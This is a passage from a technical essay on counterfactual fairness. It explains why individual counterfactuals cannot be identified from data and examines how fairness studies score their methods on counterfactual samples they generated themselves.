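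mean absolute gap = 2 · 10 · √((1 − ρ)/π).

This is 0 at ρ = 1, 11.3 points at ρ = 0 and 16.0 points at ρ = −1. A researcher who assumes the shift model will report that the predictor is perfectly fair, while one who assumes ρ = 0 will report, from the same data, that it misses perfect fairness by more than a standard deviation of the test.

Because of the square root, the gap rises steeply as soon as ρ drops below 1. It is already 1.1 points at ρ = 0.99 and 3.6 points at ρ = 0.9, so assuming ρ = 1 can be a poor approximation even when the true value is close to 1.

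Changing the causal model can reverse which admission rule is fair. Under the shift model, the single cutoff of 70 was unfair to the person who scored 65, and the separate cutoffs of 60 for A = 0 and 70 for A = 1 were fair. Both rules require a score above 70 from someone with A = 1, and the last column of the table gives the probability that this person would have scored that high with A = 1. At ρ = −1, they certainly would not have. The single cutoff would then have rejected them in either group, while the separate cutoffs admitted them only because of their group.

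The set of fair predictors also depends on ρ. At ρ = −1, one fair predictor returns X for people with A = 0 and 110 − X for people with A = 1. A college that used it would admit the highest scorers from one group and the lowest from the other. When ρ is strictly between −1 and 1, every score in one group is a possible counterpart of every score in the other. A fair predictor that uses only A and X must therefore give everyone the same output.

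Silva, who co-wrote the original counterfactual fairness paper, gives a counterexample of the same form in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). It refutes a claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. The two potential scores are jointly normal with any means, any variances and correlation ρ. The predictor is the score minus its group's mean, divided by its group's standard deviation. On the test data, this is X − 10A on a different scale. The predictor has the same distribution in both groups whatever ρ is, so it satisfies demographic parity. But a person's counterfactual output depends on ρ, the only parameter that the data leave open. In the simplest case, with both means 0 and both variances 1, a person with score x has a counterfactual score with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ².

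Silva also considers the equation X = A + ε, where the protected attribute A can take any value on a scale, and writes that even experts may misread it. The equation means that the same error term ε applies to every score a person could have had. If the person instead has a separate error for each value of A, the model is X = A + ε_A, and no experiment could distinguish the two models.

The original paper acknowledged all of this. Silva quotes its warning that researchers generally cannot falsify structural equations, even with experimental data on every variable. Kusner and colleagues asked readers to treat the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. Silva adds that they used equations with a single shared error to illustrate the ideal procedure, not as a universal recipe.

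### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the test scores are a typical example. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

The structural causal models compared here share the same finite set of observed variables. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and none affects itself through a loop. Two models agree at a level if they assign the same probability to every statement at that level. A level collapses to a lower one, relative to a model M, if every model that agrees with M at the lower level also agrees with M at the higher level. If the counterfactual level collapsed to the interventional one, an experimenter with a complete set of trial results could work out every counterfactual.

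By the theorem, the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero. To define measure, Bareinboim and colleagues group together all models that imply the same counterfactual probabilities. A finite list of probabilities describes each group, so each group is a point in a space with finitely many dimensions, and measure is ordinary volume in that space. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area in the same sense. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has probability zero of having a collapse.

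The theorem holds for almost all models, so it has exceptions. In one, a coin toss sets X and Y copies X. Experiments then determine every counterfactual, because Y does not vary once X is fixed, and models therefore cannot differ in how they pair outcomes under different values of X. The test scores would be a similar case if everyone with A = 1 scored exactly 60, since everyone else's counterfactual score would then have to be 60. Real mechanisms are not drawn at random, so the theorem alone cannot rule out that a given system is an exception. For the test scores, the spread within each group rules it out.

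Intervention never collapses to association in any model, and counterfactuals almost never collapse to intervention. The proof of the second result starts with two settings of the background variables that lead to different outcomes under some intervention, and swaps those outcomes with a small probability. Every experiment still gives the same results because the swap leaves each total unchanged, but the outcomes now belong to different people.

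In the hospital example, where some patients have a natural resistance to the disease, this method gives a second model that matches the original in all records and all possible experiments. The two models differ by half a percentage point in the share of patients who would survive both with the symptom and without it. The theorem guarantees that records and experiments leave some counterfactual question unanswered, but not that the disagreement is large or that it concerns the question a researcher cares about. In the test example, the disagreement is large and concerns that question.

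Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a related conclusion without using volume. They prove that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in the topological sense.

Neither result implies that causal inference is hopeless, as Bareinboim and colleagues note. The theorem compares a model with all others, including those with a different graph, and rules out moving up the causal hierarchy on data alone. A researcher who adds a known graph excludes most of the competing models, but this may not be enough for fairness.

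### With a full graph and no hidden common causes

Counterfactual fairness requires that the protected attribute have no effect on a particular individual, or no average effect among people who share a given record, depending on how one reads the definition. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) prove in Proposition 4 of *Causal Fairness Analysis* that neither effect is identifiable from observational data, even when the researcher knows the complete causal graph and the background variables of different equations are independent of one another, so that there are no hidden common causes. The result assumes that at least one measured variable lies on a path from the protected attribute to the outcome.

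They show the problem with an invented company that sets salaries. Sex, A, is 1 for men and 0 for women, W is job performance and Y is salary, in arbitrary units. The background variables U_W and U_Y are independent and standard normal. In both models the salary equation is

Y = A + W + U_Y.

The models differ only in the equation for performance:

| Model | Equation for performance | Performance of a woman | Performance of a man |
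|---|---|---|---|
| Original | W = −A + U_W | U_W | −1 + U_W |
| Alternative | W = −A + (−1)^A · U_W | U_W | −1 − U_W |

Both models have the same graph, and they produce the same data because a standard normal variable has the same distribution as its negative. In the original model, the salary is U_W + U_Y whether A is 0 or 1, so nobody's salary would change if their sex had been different. Under this model, the company passes the test of counterfactual fairness.

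In the alternative model, a woman's salary is U_W + U_Y and a man's is −U_W + U_Y, so the effect of being male is −2U_W. A man whose performance is 0.5 has a U_W of −1.5, so he earns 3 units more than he would have as a woman. A woman with the same performance has a U_W of 0.5 and would have earned 1 unit less as a man. The average effect over all employees is zero in both models, so comparing average salaries does not reveal these individual effects.

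This is the test example again with ρ = −1, applied to performance instead of scores. Software auditors usually have access to the program, and so know exactly how it turns a record into a prediction. Here, access to the company's pay formula would not reduce the uncertainty, because the two models share the salary equation. The uncertainty is all in the equation for performance, which describes how a person's life would have gone.

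Plečko and Bareinboim point out that both quantities depend on the joint distribution of two outcomes for the same person, and nobody can observe both at once. They contrast these quantities with broader measures that are identifiable given the graph and somewhat weaker assumptions about hidden causes. These include the average effect of A, and its effect within one group or among people who share features that A does not influence, such as age. Identification becomes a problem when a measure is conditioned on something that A does influence. If a person scored 65, the analyst can work out their U₀, but also needs to know which U₁ goes with it.

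The proposition has exceptions where the graph alone makes the effect zero, such as a predictor that uses only observed non-descendants of A. In all other cases, the researcher also has to supply the equations. Plečko and Bareinboim call knowledge of the equations "orders of magnitude stronger" than knowledge of the graph. They say that for decisions made by people, it would require reading the decision-makers' minds. That objection applies less to software, but the equations for the features are just as obscure. Additional assumptions can make up for the missing knowledge. For example, assuming that everyone keeps their rank when A changes would force ρ = 1.

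### Refuting a generator and confirming one

Data can still show that a generator of counterfactual samples is wrong. If A and X share no hidden common cause, then had the people with A = 0 had A = 1 instead, their scores would have had the same distribution as those of the people who actually have A = 1. So a researcher can run everyone with A = 0 through the generator and compare the distribution of the results with the real scores of the people with A = 1, which have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.

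| Rule for a person with A = 0 and score x | Result for a score of 65 | Mean and standard deviation over the group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 5 | 70 | 55 and 10 | Refuted |
| 60 + 0.5(x − 50) | 67.5 | 60 and 5 | Refuted |
| x + 10 | 75 | 60 and 10 | Fits |
| 110 − x | 45 | 60 and 10 | Fits |
| A random score from the other group | Any | 60 and 10 | Fits |

The second rule is an easy mistake to make. It returns the average counterfactual score under ρ = 0.5 instead of a random draw around that average, so its scores have too little spread. The last three rules pair people in three incompatible ways, but they pass equally well because the comparison covers only the groups.

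This kind of test relies on the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. If scores differ between religions only because northern families share a religion and have better schools, a correct generator returns 65 for the person who scored 65, and the test would wrongly reject the generator.

The test becomes stricter with more measured variables. The generated records must match the real ones on the joint distribution of all features, including, for example, the correlation between study hours and scores. They must also match within each subgroup that has the same values for the non-descendants of A.

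Such variables can even narrow the range of possible couplings. Suppose a researcher measures a trait that A does not affect and that has a correlation of r with scores in both groups. Both potential scores then correlate with the trait, so ρ cannot be lower than 2r² − 1. This lower bound is −0.28 for r = 0.6 and 0.62 for r = 0.9. Even with r = 0.9, the predictor X − 10A could still have a mean gap of up to 7 points.

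The same reasoning can refute the shift model. If the trait has a correlation of 0.6 with scores in one group and none in the other, ρ cannot exceed 0.8, so a rule that simply adds ten points must be wrong. But data cannot confirm that ρ = 1. When the trait predicts scores equally well in both groups, ρ could be 1 or any other value above the lower limit.

Software that learns its equations from data has the same problem, because it is trained only to match the observed distribution. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give an example with one cause T, decided by a fair coin, and a background variable U spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compare two generators that both set the outcome to U when T = 1. When T = 0, the first sets it to U − 1 and the second to −U, so in both cases the outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 0. For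 a person with T = 0 and an outcome of −0.2, the first generator gives a counterfactual outcome of 0.8 and the second gives 0.2. Both match the observed distribution exactly, so no amount of training data could distinguish them.

They also have a general method for building such pairs when a generator has two or more background variables. Those variables are usually independent standard normals, so a scatter plot of two of them is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If a generator fits the data, rotating its background variables for some values of the cause but not others gives a new generator that fits equally well. The new generator returns different counterfactuals unless the rotation doesn't change its output.

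The ρ family is an example of this. Let V and W be independent standard normal variables. Let U₀ = V and U₁ = V cos θ − W sin θ, which is the first coordinate of (V, W) after a rotation by an angle θ. The correlation ρ between U₀ and U₁ is cos θ, so increasing θ from 0 to 180 degrees lowers ρ from 1 to −1.

An auditor can observe one kind of pair directly by changing only the entry for A in a record and running the software on both versions. The auditor then learns whether the software uses A directly, but not what the rest of the record would have contained if A had been different. A counterfactual sample adds that information.

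### Dawid's objection and the replies

The statistician Philip Dawid raised this difficulty long before fairness researchers took up counterfactuals. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check a modelling assumption about one, although the conclusions may be sensitive to that assumption. Dawid considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting what a treatment will do. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know the distribution of outcomes under each, but not how a patient's two potential outcomes are correlated.

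Dawid separated questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. "I have a headache. Will aspirin help?" is about the effect of a cause, and a trial can answer it. "My headache has gone. Was it the aspirin?" is about the cause of an effect. Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, makes the same distinction: the average effect does not depend on how the two potential outcomes are related, but the effect given a person's own observed outcome does, and no one can estimate it. "Was this applicant rejected because of their race?" is also about the cause of an effect, and the counterfactual score of 75 is an answer to that kind of question.

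Dawid's paper also included a principle, which it called Jeffreys's law, that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions. The ρ family clearly violates this principle.

The journal printed the paper with seven comments, of which Judea Pearl's is the best known. One of Pearl's points in *Comment* is that some counterfactual assumptions are testable. For example, a researcher can compare trial results with ordinary records and find a failure of ignorability, the condition that a randomised trial guarantees. Monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment never makes anyone worse off, is also testable. Pearl is right, but this does not contradict the distinction between refuting and confirming, because such comparisons can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true.

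Pearl's more ambitious argument was that conclusions about counterfactuals either have practical consequences, which can be used to test them, or have none, in which case it does no harm that they depend on untestable assumptions. In the aspirin example, Pearl treated the claim that aspirin cured a person's headache as shorthand for the prediction that it will probably help the same person next time. Researchers can test this by giving people aspirin during some headaches and not others, and checking whether those it seemed to help once go on to benefit more than average. The test assumes that people stay much the same from one headache to the next, an assumption Pearl considered testable in principle.

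The argument works for headaches because they recur, but a person grows up only once, so nobody can do it as a member of each group and compare the test scores. The second half of the dilemma doesn't carry over either. A verdict that a college discriminated has consequences, since the college may have to change its rules. But even if the college changes them and follows its new students for years, the models with ρ = 1 and ρ = 0 make the same predictions about everything it would see, including the scores of future applicants. The verdict matters because it is a judgment about justice, but that does not make it testable.

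Pearl and Dawid were closer on one point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pearl reads Jeffreys's law as a requirement of identifiability, meaning that models that agree on past data should give the same answer to the question being asked. Pearl argued that this restricts the questions researchers should ask, not the models they may use to answer them. Banning counterfactuals altogether, as Pearl thought Dawid wanted, would be like banning division to avoid dividing by zero. By Pearl's standard, a model with potential scores is acceptable for estimating the average effect of A but not, without further assumptions, for reporting that one person would have scored 75.

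James Robins and Sander Greenland raised a different objection from Pearl's. They thought Dawid had focused too narrowly on randomised experiments in which everyone takes their assigned treatment, and had wrongly concluded from these that counterfactuals could be dropped even for the effects of causes.

Dawid (2021) later developed the alternative in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*. He treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision, by using existing data to predict the results of each available action. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, found this approach compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects*, go further and treat causal inference as prediction for finite populations, using only assumptions that can be tested.

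These approaches avoid the ambiguity by leaving out the question that produces it. That is reasonable for a doctor, but harder to accept for an applicant who wants to know whether they were turned down because of their race. Silva, who shares Dawid's dislike of unnecessary counterfactuals, notes that even Dawid accepts that some problems need them.

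## How fairness studies score themselves on samples they generated

Researchers who build methods to tell an individual applicant whether they were rejected because of their race also have to report how well those methods work. Nobody has the true counterfactual records, so most studies score the methods on records that the researchers generated themselves.

In the shift model, the person with A = 0 and a score of 65 has a counterfactual score of 75. A researcher can use that 75 in training, by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the predictor's outputs on the two records, or in the predictor's input, for instance as the average of the two scores, 70. The researcher can later put such pairs into a test set and report the average counterfactual gap. In their survey, Makhlouf and colleagues describe the testing step, in which the researcher generates a counterfactual for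 every record with the three-step recipe and compares the predictions. They assume that the researcher has the full causal model.

Suppose the researcher fits the shift model, trains with the penalty and gets the predictor X − 10A. For a test person whose score is 65 under A = 0 and 75 under A = 1, the outputs are 65 and 75 − 10 = 65. The gap is zero for everyone else too, so the researcher reports perfect fairness. But the measured gap would be zero even if the true correlation ρ between a person's two potential scores were 0, in which case the person's two true outputs would differ by 11.3 points on average. Keeping the test people out of the training data does not help, because their counterfactual records come from the same equations, so the score shows only that the predictor agrees with the model.

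A bad score is more informative, because it shows that the training failed even on the model's own terms.

### Comparing whole distributions of predictions

Kusner and colleagues ran the first test of this kind, on the law school data. They trained four predictors of first-year grades on 80% of the students and measured the prediction error on the rest.

| Predictor | What it uses | Typical error (RMSE) |
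|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, admission test, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and admission test | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What remains of each score after subtracting the part explained by race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | The student's estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

For its fairness test, "Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that its model with a hidden knowledge variable is true and fits the model's coefficients to the data. It then draws samples from the model, once with the students' real race and sex and once with a different race or sex. It fits the Full and Unaware predictors to both sets of samples and plots the distribution of predicted grades for each. If a predictor is fair, the two curves should coincide. The curves for race differed, more so for Full than for Unaware, while the curves for sex nearly coincided.

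Kusner and colleagues explain the result for sex with the fitted model's weights, which are 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women on earlier grades, and 1.1 for both on the admission test. The fairness test gave the result that these weights already implied. If selection into law school distorts the weights, as Fawkes and colleagues argue, it distorts the fairness test equally.

The plots do not include the two fair predictors. Fair K would have passed, since it uses only a non-descendant of race and sex in the knowledge model, which generated the samples. Fair Add is fair under a different model and would not have passed exactly. In the knowledge model, admission scores follow a Poisson distribution, whose spread grows with its mean. Race therefore changes the spread as well as the average, and subtracting an average does not remove the difference in spread. If Kusner and colleagues had generated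 the samples from the other model, Fair Add would have passed automatically instead. They openly described the experiment as a check on how the algorithm behaves with limited data when the assumed model is true.

Comparing curves is also a weaker test than the definition of counterfactual fairness requires. In the invented test, the outputs of X − 10A have the same distribution in both worlds for any ρ, so the curves coincide even if every individual's output changes.

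This comparison hardly needs generated samples. The knowledge model has no hidden common cause of race and the scores, so the predictions Black students would have received had they been white have the same distribution as white students' actual predictions. If the model fits well, the plot shows roughly the difference between the groups' actual predictions, which is a check of demographic parity.

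*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAIRE, a later method with a more elaborate generator and much the same kind of score. CLAIRE aims to train fair predictors without requiring anyone to supply a causal model. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a person's record into a short code and the other rebuilds the record from the code and the person's group. An extra term in the training objective pushes the codes towards the same distribution in every group. To generate a counterfactual, CLAIRE keeps the code, switches the group and rebuilds the record.

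The code takes the place of the background variables, so CLAIRE has an unstated causal model. For each person, it draws 20 codes and averages the records rebuilt from them. These averages vary too little to match the other group's real records. CLAIRE then learns a representation of each person, penalizing the distance between the representations of the real and generated records.

To score fairness, Ma and colleagues switched to other causal models, which they treated as ground truth. On the law school data, they used the knowledge model from Kusner and colleagues, who had called its untestable parts conjectures six years earlier.

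The score is the Wasserstein distance between the predictions under two different races, averaged over pairs of races. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the predictions under one race to turn them into the predictions under the other.

| Predictor (law school data) | Typical error (RMSE) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade for everyone | 0.952 | 0.000 |
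| Full | 0.896 | 65.656 |
| Unaware | 0.909 | 10.093 |
| Estimated knowledge, from the "true" model | 0.932 | 0.019 |
| CLAIRE (adversarial version) | 0.910 | 0.018 |

A distance of 65.656 cannot be in grade points, because guessing the same grade for everyone gives a typical error below 1. The distances must have been rescaled, and the paper doesn't give the scale, so they are useful only for ranking the predictors.

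The predictor in the fourth row was given the model that later generated its test samples, so its good score was almost guaranteed. CLAIRE's score is less circular, because its generator did not produce the test samples. But the test still compares whole distributions, and both models learned from the same students. A predictor whose outputs look alike across races will score well on this test, however it treats individuals. On the Adult data, the predictor built on the "true" model was right 74.5% of the time, the same as giving everyone one constant prediction, while CLAIRE reached 78%. This gives some reason to doubt that the "true" model is a good description of how incomes arise.

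### Comparing person by person

Counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals, and some studies measure the gap between the predictions for each person and for their generated counterfactual. These scores depend on how the generator pairs people across groups, which the data do not determine.

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, took disagreement between causal models as their starting point. They observed that requiring exact fairness under every plausible model soon leaves only predictors that give everyone the same output. So they introduced a tolerance, ε. A predictor f passes under a model if, for every person,

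|f(x, a) − f(x̂, a′)| ≤ ε,

where x̂ is the counterfactual record from that model. If the model gives a distribution of counterfactual records instead of a single one, the gap may exceed ε with probability at most δ.

Their training procedure fits each candidate model to the data, generates counterfactual records from each, and minimises

average prediction loss + λ × (sum over the models of the average of max(0, |gap| − ε)).

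The penalty is zero for anyone within the tolerance, and λ sets its weight. Russell and colleagues tried values of λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰ and kept the smallest one for which 95% of individuals met the condition in both models.

In the invented test, the candidates are the shift model, where group membership adds ten points, and a model where a hidden common cause accounts for the whole difference. A predictor of the form w(X − cA) has a gap of w|10 − c| under the first model and w|c| under the second. The larger gap is smallest at c = 5, where both equal 5w. Keeping the gap within 1 point under both models therefore requires w to be at most 0.2, which shrinks the range of outputs to a fifth of its original size or less. A tolerance of zero makes the predictor constant.

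This compromise also covers the models in between, where religion accounts for some of the ten points and northern schools for the rest. It does not cover models left off the list. If group membership does affect scores but ρ = 0, only about 26% of people stay within the tolerance.

On the law school data, the two candidate causal models were the knowledge model and the additive model behind Fair Add. On COMPAS, both candidates included hidden juvenile and adult criminality but differed in a few arrows. Russell and colleagues plotted the prediction error or accuracy for different values of ε and δ. On the law school data, the error rose towards that of a constant guess as the tolerance tightened. They reported no separate fairness score because they had chosen λ so that 95% of individuals met the tolerance. Their procedure does not limit the gaps for the other 5%, and at δ = 0.5, the loosest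 setting, half of a person's sampled counterfactuals may break the tolerance.

A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper by Russell and colleagues, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models and asked where the list would come from. The objection is fair, though training against two models at least shows that the choice of model matters. Russell and colleagues also considered averaging the fair predictors from each model, weighted by the model's probability, but rejected this because the average could be badly unfair under any one of the models.

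*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) makes the strongest claim in this literature, proving that its predictors satisfy "perfect" counterfactual fairness. The method infers a person's background values, generates the counterfactual record, and combines the real and generated records with a symmetric function, which gives the same result in either order. The predictor uses only this combination and the background values.

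For the person who scored 65, the average of 65 and 75 is 70. Had this person had A = 1 and scored 75, the generated record would have been 65, and the average would still be 70. The predictor takes this average as input, so its output would not change. But if ρ were really −1, the person's score with A = 1 would have been 45. The shift model would pair that with 35, and the average would fall from 70 to 40. The predictor is perfectly fair relative to the model, which Zuo and colleagues assume is known.

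The experiments used sex as the protected attribute and learned the causal model's equations from data with two versions of a variational autoencoder. One version had a single hidden code per person, and the other split the code into a part for the features sex affects and a part for the other features. The score was the average absolute gap between the prediction for a test person and the prediction for that person's counterfactual, which was generated by the same autoencoder that the method used.

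| Data | Assumed model | Ordinary predictor | Predictor with a training penalty | Fair representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | One code | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| Adult | Split code | 0.229 | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| Law school | One code | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Law school | Split code | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.108 |

According to the theorem, the last column should contain only zeros. But on the law school data with the split code, the "perfect" method removed only a fifth of the ordinary predictor's gap and did slightly worse than the penalty, which has no guarantee. This is probably because the theorem holds the background values fixed, while the autoencoder in the experiment had to infer them again from the generated record. It may not infer the same values, so converting 65 to the other group and back may not return exactly 65. If so, the column measures the autoencoder's consistency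 with itself.

Zuo and colleagues did not report a measured gap for a predictor that uses only the inferred background values, because they took the gap to be zero by construction.

The two models agree closely about the ordinary predictor, but this is not independent confirmation, because they were built on the same assumptions about which features sex affects and trained on the same records. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can be consistent with the data, and that this limits their method and every method they compared it with.

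### Replacing the counterfactual test

Duong, Li and Xu (2023) write in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* that earlier studies generated both the original and the counterfactual samples from a causal model, and that such samples are hard to verify because the causal model is unidentifiable. They proposed a training method that needs no causal model and scored it without counterfactual samples.

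The training method uses three networks. An encoder turns a person's features into a representation Z. One predictor estimates the outcome from Z alone, and a second uses both Z and the protected attribute A. The encoder is trained so that the first predictor is accurate and the second does no better. At the optimum, A adds no information about the outcome once Z is known.

Data can test that condition, but the condition is not the same as counterfactual fairness. If first-year grades depend only on the admission test score, the raw score meets the condition, because A adds no information about grades once the score is known. Yet a predictor that uses the raw score has a ten-point gap under the shift model.

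Duong and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness differs from the original. The original conditions both sides on the person's actual group, but theirs conditions each side on a different group. Read literally, it compares people from different groups who have the same record, so any predictor that does not use the protected attribute A satisfies it. This may be a misprint, but they justify their scoring with the same idea, that a pair of similar individuals can stand in for a person and their counterfactual. In the red car example, two red car owners of different races can have the same record without being each other's counterfactuals.

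To compare their method with Kusner and colleagues' method, the researchers needed causal models after all, so they drew two graphs for each dataset. They ran every experiment 100 times on random splits of the data. The results below are for linear regression on the law school data and logistic regression on COMPAS.

| Result | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, Wasserstein distance (lower counts as fairer) | 0.019 | 0.070 |
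| Law school, Gaussian distance (lower counts as fairer) | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS, balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.623 |
| COMPAS, Theil index (lower counts as fairer) | 0.615 | 0.286 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on people who reoffended and people who did not, so 0.500 is no better than chance. Changing only the graph turned a useless predictor into a mediocre one. On the law school data, which graph gave the fairer predictor depends on which of the two distances is used. On Adult, the choice of graph hardly mattered, and balanced accuracy was 0.515 with both. Duong and colleagues suggest that misspecified causal models may explain the poor results.

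The paper leaves unclear what its substitute scores measure. The Gaussian distance (maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel) compares two sets of predictions by how similar the predictions are within each set and between the sets. The Wasserstein distance also compares two sets, but the paper doesn't specify which sets it uses for either distance. If they are the predictions for the two groups, both distances measure departures from demographic parity. If they are predictions on real and counterfactual records, the scores depend on the counterfactual samples they were meant to avoid. In either case, the distances don't compare similar individuals.

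A group measure can sometimes substitute for counterfactual fairness, but choosing the right one requires knowing the causal graph. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives conditions under which the two are equivalent. On a graph with measurement error, the matching group measure is demographic parity. When selection into the data depends on the outcome, it is equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in each group. When selection depends on the features, it is calibration, which means that a given prediction is equally reliable in each group.

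For COMPAS and Adult, the substitute was the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It gives person i a "benefit" computed from the prediction ŷ and the true outcome y, both either 0 or 1:

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1.

The benefit is 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a wrong prediction of 1, and 0 for a wrong prediction of 0. With μ as the average benefit, the version called the Theil index is

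(1/n) Σ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ),

which is zero when everyone has the same benefit. The formula contains neither A nor any counterfactual. Anyone could shuffle the race column after the predictions were made, and the index would not change. A perfectly accurate predictor scores zero even if the outcomes it predicts are entirely the product of discrimination.

The COMPAS results show how far the index can differ from counterfactual fairness. With the first graph, logistic regression predicted "will not reoffend" for nearly everyone, as its balanced accuracy of 0.500 suggests. If it did so for everyone, and 54% of the defendants did not reoffend, which is about right for these data, then those 54% have a benefit of 1, the others have 0, and μ is 0.54. The Theil index would then be ln(1/0.54) = 0.616, and the reported value is 0.615.

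A predictor that gives everyone the same answer is counterfactually fair under every causal model, yet this one ties for the worst Theil index in the table. Ordinary logistic regression with race and sex among its inputs scores 0.285, which makes it more than twice as fair by this measure. The tie is with the paper's version of Russell and colleagues' method, which apparently became nearly constant too. The match with 0.616 also implies that 1 stands for reoffending, so a defendant whom the software wrongly flags as a future offender counts as having received a double benefit.

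Duong and colleagues' own method has the lowest Theil index on COMPAS (0.211) and on Adult (0.090), and they conclude that it performs best on fairness. Their diagnosis of the generated samples is right, but their scores measure other things. Statistical tests over the 100 runs support the ranking, with p-values below 0.05, but they test whether random splits of the data explain the differences, not whether the index measures counterfactual fairness.

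### How the generator's error reaches the score

Researchers who do use generated samples can at least work out how much a wrong one matters. Let x be a person's real features, x* the true counterfactual features and x̂ the generated ones. The true and measured gaps are

G = |f(x, a) − f(x*, a′)| and Ĝ = |f(x, a) − f(x̂, a′)|.

Suppose the predictor has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the features by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The two gaps share their first term, so by the triangle inequality

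|G − Ĝ| ≤ |f(x*, a′) − f(x̂, a′)| ≤ L‖x* − x̂‖.

If a predictor's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, the measured gap is wrong by at most L times the distance between the generated and the true counterfactual. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that, for its own training method, the average gap is at most Lε if the generator is never off by more than ε. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, bound the true gap by the measured penalty plus a term for the generator's error.

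The bound can be exact, for example with the predictor X − 10A, which has L = 1. For the person who scored 65, the shift model generates a counterfactual score of 75, so the measured gap is |65 − (75 − 10)| = 0. If the true counterfactual score is 45, the generated score is off by 30 points, and the true gap is |65 − (45 − 10)| = 30.

Part of the distance is ordinary estimation error. Let x_M be the counterfactual that the assumed model would give if the researcher knew its coefficients perfectly. Then

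‖x* − x̂‖ ≤ ‖x* − x_M‖ + ‖x_M − x̂‖.

More data and better training shrink the last term but don't reduce ‖x* − x_M‖, the distance between the true counterfactual and the one from the assumed model. A study that scores its predictor on counterfactuals from the assumed model replaces x* with x_M, which sets that distance to zero by definition.

The researcher also cannot estimate this distance by checking that the generated records look like real ones, because the rules x + 10 and 110 − x both pass that check. Further assumptions may leave only a few candidates. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues assume that only one feature is affected and that it always rises or always falls with its background variable. This leaves two candidates per person, and they train against the less favourable generator. A more general remedy is to compute the range over all models that fit the data.

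A researcher can control L, however. A predictor whose output changes little with the features has a small L, so its measured gap cannot be far wrong. It is also less accurate, as with the compromise predictor that used a fifth of the original range. The bound is not useful for yes-or-no decisions. A rule that admits everyone above 70 has no finite Lipschitz constant, and an error of one point in the generated score can turn a rejection into an admission.

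### Simulated data with a known model

Researchers can directly measure how far generated counterfactuals are from the true ones only in simulated data. They write down the equations, draw the background variables and compute each person's factual and counterfactual records, so the true counterfactuals are known.

Such tests are good at exposing mistakes. Ma and colleagues, the inventors of CLAIRE, illustrate one with an invented example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the type of car a person buys. The equations are

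X₁ = A + U + ε₁, Y = X₁ + ε_Y, X₂ = Y + ε₂,

where X₁ is education, Y is salary, X₂ is the car, and the ε terms are independent noise. Consider a predictor of salary of the form W₁X₁ + W₂X₂ + W_A·A. Changing A by 1 moves both education and the car by 1, so the true gap is |W₁ + W₂ + W_A|. Now suppose the researcher reverses the last arrow and believes that the car affects salary. The car then counts as a non-descendant of race, and the measured gap is only |W₁ + W_A|.

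If the noise terms all have the same variance, the most accurate predictor from education and car is (X₁ + X₂)/2. Subtracting A/2 brings its measured gap to zero, but the true gap is 0.5, half the effect of race on salary.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of using a wrong causal graph on simulated data with four groups, comparing a predictor trained with a penalty under the true graph with one trained under the reversed graph. The reversed graph lowered the typical prediction error from 1.32 to 1.29 but raised the Wasserstein distance under the true model from 3.32 to 3.84. With real data, a researcher would have seen the gain in accuracy but could not have measured the loss in fairness. A second wrong graph, which omitted the arrow from the protected attribute to a feature, did the most damage in comparisons involving the two smallest groups, each 5% of the data.

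CLAIRE scored 2.58 in the first of these simulations, where a perfectly fair predictor would score 0. A predictor that received the true graph and used only non-descendants of the protected attribute did worse, scoring 3.07. Even the correct model did not bring the score close to 0, probably because the predictor has to estimate the hidden variable from noisy records.

Zuo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 3,000 people and one feature. Their fair representation had an average gap of 0.000, compared with 1.250 for the ordinary predictor and 0.257 for the predictor with a penalty. In their equation, the effect of A varies from person to person with a second background variable, which does not affect the feature when A = 0. The record of a person with A = 0 therefore contains no information about what the feature would have been with A = 1, so a gap of exactly zero means that the method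 used the simulation's own equations and background values. The test confirms the theorem and checks the code, but it omits inferring the counterfactual feature from the data, which is impossible with real people.

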